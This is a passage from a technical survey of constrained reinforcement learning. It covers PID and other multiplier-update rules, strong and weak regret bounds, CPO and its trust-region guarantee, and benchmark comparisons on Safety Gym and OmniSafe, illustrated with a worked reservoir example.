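$$\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta \dot g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ddot x + \left(A + \beta\,\nabla g \nabla^\top g\right)\dot x + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0.$$

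The matrix $\nabla g\nabla^\top g$ is the outer product of a vector with itself, so it is positive semidefinite. It damps only movement that changes the cost. The new term doesn't shift the solution, because it vanishes once the cost stops changing.

In the reservoir, the equation becomes $\ddot p + a\beta\,\dot p + ab\,(p-0.3) = 0$. With the same rates as before and $\beta = 1$, $p$ swings from one side of the limit to the other, and each swing is about a sixth the size of the last. With $\beta = 2$, the oscillation disappears.

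Damping can't help the controller at the start of this section, because its policy jumps between the extremes whatever the update rule. Damping works only if the policy changes gradually and can settle between the extremes.

The second addition is a *derivative* term, proportional to how fast the cost is rising. In the general equation, it weakens both the spring and the existing friction, and adds a force that depends on how the constraint curves along the direction of travel. Where the constraint curves upwards, so that the cost is set to accelerate, this force pushes the cost down in advance. Stooke and colleagues warn that acting on such a prediction may also make the system unstable.

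The reservoir example has no curvature, so the derivative term only acts like extra weight on a spring. A derivative gain of 300 would halve the first overshoot, from 0.2 to 0.1, but the later swings would not shrink any further. The derivative term limits how far the cost first rises, and the proportional term makes the oscillation die out.

With all three terms the rule is a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), one of the most common devices in control engineering. At each iteration the algorithm computes the excess $\Delta = J_C - d$ and the rise in cost since the last measurement, $\partial = \max(0, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})$. It adds the excess to a running sum, $I \leftarrow \max(0, I + \Delta)$, and sets

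$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\right).$$

With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary multiplier update. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it never slows a decrease.

With the proportional and derivative terms added, the multiplier rises and falls sooner than it would with the integral term alone. Take ten-day reservoir episodes with a limit of three unserved days, and let $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.05$ and $K_D = 0.1$. Suppose the running sum of excesses is 8, the last batch averaged four unserved days and the new batch averages five. The excess is 2, the sum becomes 10 and the rise from the last batch is 1, so the multiplier is $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8$. The integral term alone would give 0.5. If the next batch averages three days, the limit, the multiplier drops to 0.5. If the one after that averages two, the multiplier is 0.35, while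 the integral term alone would give 0.45.

The integral term is still necessary. With the proportional term alone, the multiplier would be 0 whenever the cost was at the limit, but the reservoir needs a multiplier of 1. With $K_P = 5$, the multiplier would reach 1 only at $p = 0.5$, so the policy would settle at 0.2 over the limit.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO on Safety Gym, where a simulated robot collects reward by reaching goals and incurs cost by touching hazards during 1,000-step episodes. With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most tasks. The detailed comparisons used four tasks, ranging from a simple point robot with a cost limit of 25 per episode to Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, with cost limits of 50 and 200. PPO without a constraint far exceeded all of these limits, so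 the constraints did restrict the agents.

In one Doggo task, the ordinary update with $K_I = 0.01$ produced oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped them at all four limits. In another Doggo task, the researchers varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude. Without a proportional term, a large enough $K_I$ also removed the oscillations but lowered the return. With $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation fell to the noise level for any $K_I$ above $10^{-4}$, and returns stayed fairly high up to a $K_I$ of about $10^{-1}$.

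A high $K_I$ reduces return because the integral term turns noise in the measured cost into large changes in the multiplier. The measurement is noisy because each update relies on the few episodes that end in the current batch. Over the first 500 iterations, the weight on cost swung between its extremes, and while it is near its maximum, the agent learns almost nothing about reward. With a moderate $K_I$ and a proportional term, the multiplier held fairly steady, and the agent could learn about reward at every iteration. The proportional term would also pass on noise, so the researchers smoothed it with a moving average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy too cautious.

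To compare methods over a whole training run, Stooke and colleagues added up the excess cost at every iteration, counting iterations under the limit as zero. The proportional term lowered this total in all four tasks for every $K_I$ below about $10^{-1}$. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Each result was an average of four runs.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot, with or without a proportional term. The researchers also raised the limit after five million training steps, from 10 to 35 in the point-robot task and from 50 to 100 in a task with a car. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

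The right values for these gains depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier must also grow tenfold, and a controller with unchanged gains behaves as if they were a tenth as large. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. Learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. However, the researchers chose the PID gains by hand and left a theory for choosing them to later work.

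### A larger comparison

The most extensive independent comparison is less favourable. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained 2,480 agents with PPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning. Four were navigation tasks, and in the other four a simulated robot had to run as fast as it could while keeping to a speed constraint. On each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and plotted the resulting return against the cost. They then chose two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. At each limit they compared the best fixed multiplier according to the plot, the ordinary update, and PID. They ran every configuration with ten random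 seeds, for 35 million steps per run.

The paper reports the mean cost over the last 5% of training, averaged over the seeds. The counts below show how many settings had a mean above the limit.

| | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the tighter limit (8 tasks) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Over the looser limit (8 tasks) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Over the limit in total (16 settings) | 7 | 4 | 7 |
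| Largest excess, relative to the limit | 27% | 11% | 175% |
| Highest return among methods within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three methods ended above the limit, though the ordinary update exceeded it least often and by the smallest margins. The ranking also changed with the limit. In a button-pressing task, only the ordinary update met a limit of 10, but at 25 it went over and PID had the best result within the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that researchers should test at several limits.

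These results are weak evidence about damping. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with $K_P = K_I = 10^{-4}$ and no derivative term, while the ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. In the setting where PID did worst, the final cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Under the update rules as written in the paper, that excess of 17.5 adds about 0.6 to the multiplier at each ordinary update. Under PID, it adds less than 0.002 to the integral term, and the proportional term contributes another 0.002. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The gains aren't directly comparable because the two set-ups scale costs and gradients differently, but a proportional term this small can hardly have damped the oscillations. PID's costs may have been high at the tighter limits simply because the multiplier was still too low when training ended.

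Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that using a single setting is a limitation, and say that setting is the most common one in practice. If so, the comparison is a good reason for caution when using PID without tuning it.

Even after a search over 25 values, the chosen fixed multiplier put the mean cost over the limit in seven settings and far below it in others, for instance at 4.8 against a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations to the smoothing of their curves. The fixed multiplier also had the widest spread between seeds on all four running tasks with a limit of 400. On HalfCheetah, its mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, compared with standard deviations of 191 for the ordinary update and 62 for PID. This fits the reservoir example, where a small error in a fixed multiplier changes the policy completely. Updating the multiplier corrects each run according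 to its own cost.

In the plot for the Hopper robot, return rises steeply with cost up to about 25, then more slowly, and then steeply again beyond about 300. The true curve can't steepen again, because the best return in a CMDP is a concave function of the cost limit. Either the agents fell short of the best policies in the middle range, or noise between the seeds distorted the curve. If the agents fell short, some of the apparent difference between multiplier rules may come from how well PPO happened to train.

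### Reacting sooner

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to shorten the delay between a change in the cost and the change in the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which changes the PID rule in two ways. First, the controller's target starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the reservoir policy starts at five unserved days per episode, with a limit of three and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target is about 4.5 after ten updates and 3.1 after fifty. This allows some violation early on but leads to fewer abrupt changes in the multiplier later. Second, an observer continuously estimates the effect on the cost of everything except the multiplier, such as noise or the policy's continuing pursuit of reward, and the controller adjusts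 the multiplier to offset it. With particular gains, the rule reduces to PID.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with four reinforcement learning algorithms on two tasks. It lowered the share of training spent in violation in all eight comparisons with PID, and PID did better than the ordinary update in seven. The rates under ADRC were still between 29% and 71%, so it reduces violations during training but doesn't come close to eliminating them. In a sensitivity test with PPO, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as sparing the designer most of the tuning. PID's rate was 79%, which was worse than any of these ADRC settings.

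Oscillation is a bigger problem when every state has its own constraint and therefore needs its own multiplier. With continuous states, a neural network has to compute the multiplier from the state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a network oscillates more than a single multiplier. The network generalises, so an overshoot in one state also raises the multiplier in similar states that are safe. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, the network may also lose the high multiplier it had learned there.

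The first part of their remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting. Stooke and colleagues had noted that a squared penalty produces nearly the same damping as their proportional term, along with an extra curvature term that may counteract it. The second part changes how the network is trained. The algorithm calculates what each state's multiplier should be after the update and fits the network to those targets, as in ordinary supervised learning, instead of updating its parameters by gradient ascent.

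A multiplier that starts at 0 stays there until the first violation. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. At a distance $h$ below the limit, the penalty is $-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log h$, where $\tau$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Its slope, $1/(\tau h)$, acts as the multiplier. In the reservoir example this slope has to be 1, so the policy settles where $h = 1/\tau$. With $\tau = 20$, it diverts on 25% of days instead of 30% and loses 0.05 of return a day. This loss equals $1/\tau$, the paper's bound for one constraint before an additional term for an exploration bonus. The barrier responds before the cost reaches the limit, but it also keeps the policy slightly below the limit. Yang and colleagues overstate the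 contrast when they say that the Lagrangian method applies no penalty near the limit, because a multiplier that has risen stays positive for some time after the violation ends.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same aim but keeps the multiplier. A squared penalty on the multiplier is enough to make its all-or-nothing response continuous, but the multiplier still stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit. The method adds a term based on how much cost varies between the current trajectories, so that the multiplier can rise while the policy is still within the limit.

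### Violations that cancel and violations that don't

The theory of primal-dual methods long had nothing to say against oscillation, because its usual measure of success ignores it. That measure is *regret*, the total shortfall over a run of learning. For $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the *weak* and *strong* regret for a constraint are

$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

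Weak regret for constraint violations lets a policy under the limit offset one that is over it, while strong regret counts the policy under the limit as zero. Both have a counterpart for return, which adds up how far each policy's return falls short of the best feasible policy's. The measure Stooke and colleagues used on Safety Gym is the same as strong regret for constraint violations.

In each ten-update cycle of the reservoir, three policies exceed the limit by 0.7 and seven are under it by 0.3. The weak regret over a cycle is $2.1 - 2.1 = 0$, and the strong regret is 2.1. After 10,000 updates, the weak regret has hardly changed, while the strong regret is about 2,100 and growing at the same rate. Return behaves the same way, because "always divert" earns 0.7 more than the best feasible policy and "always supply" earns 0.3 less.

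A useful bound on regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes that a sublinear bound on strong regret implies one on weak regret, but not the reverse. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues proved bounds for primal-dual methods on weak regret only, and asked whether an efficient primal-dual algorithm could achieve one on strong regret.

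Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer. The obstacle was that ordinary primal-dual methods converge only on average over all the policies from training, while sublinear strong regret requires most of the individual policies to be good. They proved *last-iterate convergence*, which means that the current policy's violation and its shortfall in return both tend to zero.

They get there by adding curvature to both sides of the Lagrangian:

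$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\left(H(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. In the reservoir, the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is now $p = 1/(1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau})$, which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises instead of jumping at $\lambda = 1$. Because of the squared term, each update first reduces the multiplier by a small fraction and then adds the excess cost, so old violations gradually stop counting. The distance to the solution then shrinks by a constant factor per update, down to an error that depends on the step size.

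But that is the solution to a slightly different problem. The reservoir policy settles at about $p = 0.40$ with $\tau = 0.1$, a violation of 0.10, and at about 0.31 with $\tau = 0.01$. The proof therefore sets $\tau$ in proportion to $K^{-1/7}$, where $K$ is the length of the planned run, and uses an even smaller step size.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them by counting, and it keeps exploring by treating rarely tried actions as better than they have looked so far. With high probability, the strong regret for return and for every constraint is then at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$, which is barely sublinear. Halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. With a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, which ordinary primal-dual methods achieve for weak regret, it would take four times as many.

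The theorem shows that the share of episodes whose policy exceeds a limit by more than any fixed amount tends to zero. It requires a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare. It doesn't cover neural networks, and it doesn't rule out violations altogether, since an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

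The method did better in simulation than the bound suggests. Müller and colleagues tested it on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and constraint conflict, because otherwise the constraint would have been too easy to meet for oscillation to appear. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. With the added terms, the oscillation died down and the policies converged. The ordinary method did better on weak regret, however. They chose the step size and $\tau$ by experiment, because with the values from the proof the benefit takes many more episodes to appear.

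Later the same year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gave a primal-dual algorithm, also for finitely many states and actions, that keeps both strong regret and strong violation to order $\sqrt{K}$. A learner of this kind therefore no longer has to accept a slower rate to prevent safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones.

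## How does constrained policy optimization keep each update near the limit?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the lag of a primal-dual multiplier by solving for a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. At each update, CPO uses the current policy's data to predict the return and cost of similar policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to meet the limit.

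### Predicting the next policy's cost

Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $A_C^\pi$ be its cost advantage. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; E_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\; a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

This equation is exact, but the average is over the states that $\pi'$ would visit, which the agent can't observe until it runs $\pi'$. CPO replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_\pi$, so the agent can estimate the average from data it already has by giving more weight to the sampled actions that $\pi'$ would choose more often. The result is a *surrogate* for the true change in cost. CPO uses the same kind of surrogate for return.

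The surrogate is exact in the original reservoir because there is only one state. Suppose instead that diverting leaves the reservoir low the next day, and that households go without water only if the controller diverts on a low day. A controller that diverts with probability $p$ every day finds the reservoir low on a share $p$ of days, so its average cost is $p^2$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.25. For a new probability $p'$, the surrogate gives $0.25 + (p' - 0.5)$, which is 0.30 at $p' = 0.55$. The true cost there is 0.3025. The surrogate leaves out the extra low days that come from diverting more often. The error is $(p'-0.5)^2$, which is small for small changes and grows quickly for large ones.

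Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error for any CMDP:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^\pi(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,E_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\bigr].$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. The proof first bounds the effect of replacing the new policy's state distribution with the old one's, which changes the average cost advantage by at most $\epsilon_C$ times the total difference between the distributions. It then shows that this total difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D_{TV}$, because a different action now can affect every later state. A matching lower bound holds for return.

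### From a guaranteed update to a practical one

Each update could use these bounds directly, maximising the lower bound on return while keeping the upper bound on cost within the limit. If the first policy were feasible, every later one would be too, and the return would never fall. But the steps would be very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In the reservoir with low days, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and with a limit equivalent to 0.3 a day, this update would move the controller from $p = 0.5$ to only about 0.5025, although any $p$ up to 0.547 is feasible.

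CPO therefore drops the error terms and restricts the size of the step instead:

$$\max_\pi\; E_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}E_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The last condition defines the *trust region*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the bar denotes its average over the states the current policy visits. Without the cost constraint, this is the update used by the Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) algorithm.

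With $\delta = 0.01$, the trust region would let the reservoir controller raise $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.57. The surrogate constraint stops it at 0.55, where the true cost is 0.0025 over the limit. The next update starts from the cost measured at 0.55 and brings the cost back to almost exactly 0.3 a day. In this example the errors don't build up, because each update begins with a new measurement.

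### Solving for the step

A neural network has too many parameters for CPO to solve this problem directly. CPO approximates the two surrogates by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic, both of which are accurate for small steps:

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta.$$

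The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The solution has the form

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of cost and $\kappa$ sets the length of the step. The *dual* problem, which solves for these two numbers instead of thousands of parameters, is small enough to solve at every update. For a single constraint, Achiam and colleagues give the answer as a formula.

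The reservoir with dry days shows how $\lambda$ affects the update. Suppose the parameters are the probabilities of diverting on a dry day and on any other day, and both start at 0.3, which puts the average cost exactly at the limit. Diverting gains 2 on a dry day and 1 on any other, so the step is proportional to $(2-\lambda,\; 1-\lambda)$. Since one day in five is dry, the average cost stays at 0.3 only if $\lambda = 1.2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of diverting rises to 0.43 on dry days and falls to 0.27 on other days, which increases the return by 0.026 a day without raising the average cost.

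If a primal-dual method started from the same policy with its multiplier at 0, a step of the same size would raise both probabilities and bring the average cost to 0.36. CPO's multiplier of 1.2 applies only to this update. As the policy approaches diverting on every dry day, the multiplier that CPO computes approaches 1, its value in the exact solution.

For a large network, even $H^{-1}$ is impractical to compute, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ using only products of $H$ with vectors. It then checks whether the proposed step satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays within the trust region, this time without the straight-line and quadratic approximations. If the step fails, CPO shortens it by a fixed factor and checks again. This is called a backtracking line search. The check uses the same batch of data as the proposal, so it can't detect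 an unrepresentative batch or an incorrect surrogate.

When the policy is far over the limit, the trust region may contain no policy that meets it. If the dry-day controller diverts half the time on all days, its average cost is 0.5, and one step can lower that by only about 0.07. CPO then ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1}b.$$

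After two of these recovery steps, the cost is about 0.36. A single step can then bring it down to the limit, so the ordinary update can resume.

### What the guarantee allows

Combining the bound on the surrogate's error with the size of the trust region gives CPO's guarantee. If the algorithm solves its update exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

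With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is $0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 / 0.0001$, or about 140. A typical benchmark limit is 25, but that is an undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.5. If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a permitted excess of 140 allows every policy, even one that incurs a cost at every step. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 in their experiments. With the same $\epsilon_C$, the permitted excess would be about 560 and the largest possible total 200.

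The bound is this loose because it assumes that every change in the policy has the worst possible effect on every later state. In the reservoir with low days, the step from 0.5 to 0.55 produced a discounted excess of about 0.25, while the bound allowed about 105. A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but slowly. The permitted excess is roughly proportional to $\delta$, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks with the step, so reducing the permitted excess from 140 to 1 would take a trust region about 140 times smaller.

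Achiam and colleagues describe the guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". They also write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but this is true only of the update that includes the error terms. For the practical update, the amount by which the cost may exceed the limit doesn't grow with the number of updates, and it falls to zero once the policy stops changing. This guarantee applies to the expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit by more. It also assumes exact values for the costs and advantages, whereas the agent has only estimates from a batch of episodes. It doesn't cover recovery steps, which CPO takes when its update has no solution.

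### The original experiments

Because the worst-case bound is so weak, the case for CPO depends on its experimental results. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two kinds of simulated task, using a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid as the robots, with limits from 0.1 to 10. In Circle, a robot earned the most reward by running around a wide circle, but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the point mass, the circle was 30 units across and the strip 5 units wide. In Gather, a robot received a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and a cost of 1 for each bomb. Without a constraint, TRPO exceeded the limit in every task.

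CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. A primal-dual method with the same trust region steps, used for comparison, usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method's cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Keeping the ant inside the strip then required a larger penalty, but the multiplier rose too slowly and the cost spiked.

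Starting the multiplier at a high value, 1,000, kept the point robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return. Achiam and colleagues write that a high starting value also wouldn't reliably prevent a spike like the one in Ant-Circle, because the multiplier may already have fallen by the time the agent learns something new.

Fixed penalties of 1 and 5 per unit of cost both failed on the same task. With a penalty of 1, the ant maximised its reward but ran up very large costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The reservoir controller changes in the same way when its penalty passes 1.

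Most of these results concern a stricter cost than the real one. In every task except Point-Gather, CPO limited

$$C^+ = C + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ comes from a second network that predicts how likely the robot is to enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Achiam and colleagues call this cost shaping. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that meets the limit on $C^+$ also meets it on $C$, usually with some room to spare. The extra term also gives the agent a signal before it crosses the boundary. Without shaping, CPO came close to the limit on the true cost, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining violation.

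### CPO on harder benchmarks

Two years later, the Safety Gym benchmark gave the opposite result. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, trained CPO and two Lagrangian methods on 18 navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They normalized the scores so that PPO without a constraint scores 1 on every measure. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit.

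| | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by more than half the amount that policies trained without a constraint did. On the six tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's but lower than unconstrained TRPO's 1.513. OpenAI's benchmark announcement, *Safety Gym*, described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO".

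The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand, used three random seeds and ran CPO without cost shaping. The Lagrangian methods also lost most of the return. PPO-Lagrangian got no return with the Doggo robot, and a robot that achieves nothing may touch few hazards. The six tasks with the simple point robot are better evidence. In those tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of unconstrained PPO's return with 1.4% of its violation, while CPO kept all of the return with 35% of the violation.

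CPO did better in a later benchmark that used different code, although the Lagrangian methods still came closer to the limit in navigation tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results after ten million training steps on six running tasks with a speed constraint and eight navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25.

| | Running tasks within the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 8) | Mean cost in navigation |
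| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO, no constraint | 0 | 0 | 182 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 33 |

CPO met the limit in every running task and in no navigation task. Its mean cost of 40 is still much closer to 25 than to the unconstrained 182. The Lagrangian methods also broke the limit in most navigation tasks, but by less on average. CPO did have an advantage over PPO-Lagrangian during training. According to OmniSafe, both methods chased high rewards with fluctuating violations, and PPO-Lagrangian's violations fluctuated more. (A PID-controlled multiplier reduced PPO-Lagrangian's largest violations considerably.)

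### Why the errors hurt CPO more

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those CPO was first tested on. But the Lagrangian methods also learned from noisy estimates, and they roughly kept to the limit. Two features of CPO's update help explain the difference.

One is the way CPO calculates the price. When the policy is exactly on the limit, and more reward means more cost, the formula is

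$$\lambda = \frac{g^\top H^{-1} b}{b^\top H^{-1} b}.$$

The agent has only a noisy estimate of the cost gradient $b$. In a network with thousands of parameters, random noise is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so it has little effect on the numerator of the formula for the constraint's multiplier. But it always adds to the denominator. If the noise is as large as the true gradient, measured in the $H^{-1}$ norm, the calculated multiplier is half what it should be, and the step raises the true cost. A Lagrangian method doesn't have this bias because it sets its multiplier from the measured cost, not the cost gradient.

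Achiam and colleagues ran into a related problem with their more complex robots. One setting in the method for estimating cost advantages made the estimated cost gradient much too large, so CPO took unsafe steps until they changed the setting.

CPO also keeps no record of past violations, because it solves for a new multiplier at each update. This avoids the lag of a Lagrangian multiplier, but it can leave a persistent error uncorrected. Suppose the limit is 25 and each new policy's cost is 5 higher than predicted. CPO chooses an update predicted to bring the cost to 25, but the cost comes out at 30. The same thing happens at the next update, and this can go on indefinitely. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the cost came down.

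Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, add that the constraint influences CPO only when the policy is already close to the limit. Until then, CPO takes the same steps as TRPO, which may lead straight towards the limit. If its estimates are noisy, CPO then tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate around it.

Sampling errors may also explain why CPO did better in OmniSafe's running tasks than in its navigation tasks. In the running tasks, the cost depends on the robot's current speed, which is easy to predict. In navigation, the cost depends on rare contacts with hazards whose positions change every episode, so a batch of the same size gives a much less reliable estimate.

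### Projecting back onto the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step that ignores the cost. If the resulting policy violates the surrogate constraint, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. PCPO needs no line search or separate recovery rule because one formula covers both feasible and infeasible policies.

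In the dry-day reservoir example, both probabilities start at 0.3. The first step raises them to 0.40 and 0.35, with an average cost of 0.36. If the algorithm measures distance by KL divergence, the projection then lowers both by 0.06, to 0.34 and 0.29. The net change is in the same direction as CPO's step but only about a third as large, because the projection undoes much of the first step. The return rises by 0.008 a day, compared with 0.026 for CPO.

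For a feasible policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. For an infeasible policy, the projection may have to go well outside the trust region. From an average cost of 0.5, PCPO would reach 0.3 in one update, while CPO would need three updates. The $\delta$ in PCPO's bound is then larger and grows with the square of the current violation. Here it rises from 0.01 to 0.09, which triples the permitted excess for the same $\epsilon_C$. PCPO recovers faster, but it relies on the surrogate at distances where the surrogate is less accurate.

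Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over two robot tasks and two traffic management tasks. OmniSafe's figures don't show the same advantage over CPO. PCPO stayed within the limit in all six running tasks and one navigation task, but its mean cost in navigation was 43, slightly higher than CPO's, and it earned less reward than CPO in every running task. The lower rewards are consistent with the shorter steps in the reservoir example.

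### Changing the shape of the trust region

The method of Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO, makes the limit part of the distance measure. It adds a term to the KL divergence that becomes infinite as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. Any trust region of finite size then contains only feasible policies. If the term uses a logarithm, and $u$ is the share of the old distance to the limit that remains after the update, it equals

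$$\beta\left(\log u + \frac{1}{u} - 1\right),$$

where the designer chooses $\beta$. This is 0 when the distance stays the same and grows without bound as $u$ approaches 0. With $\beta = 1$ and a trust region of 0.01, an update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining distance. After ten updates, at least a quarter of the original distance is left. The policy therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, whereas CPO can cover the whole distance in one step.

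The barrier penalty in the previous section was part of the objective, so it kept the final policy below the limit. In C-TRPO, the barrier affects only the size and direction of each step and doesn't change which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of the method converges to the best feasible policy.

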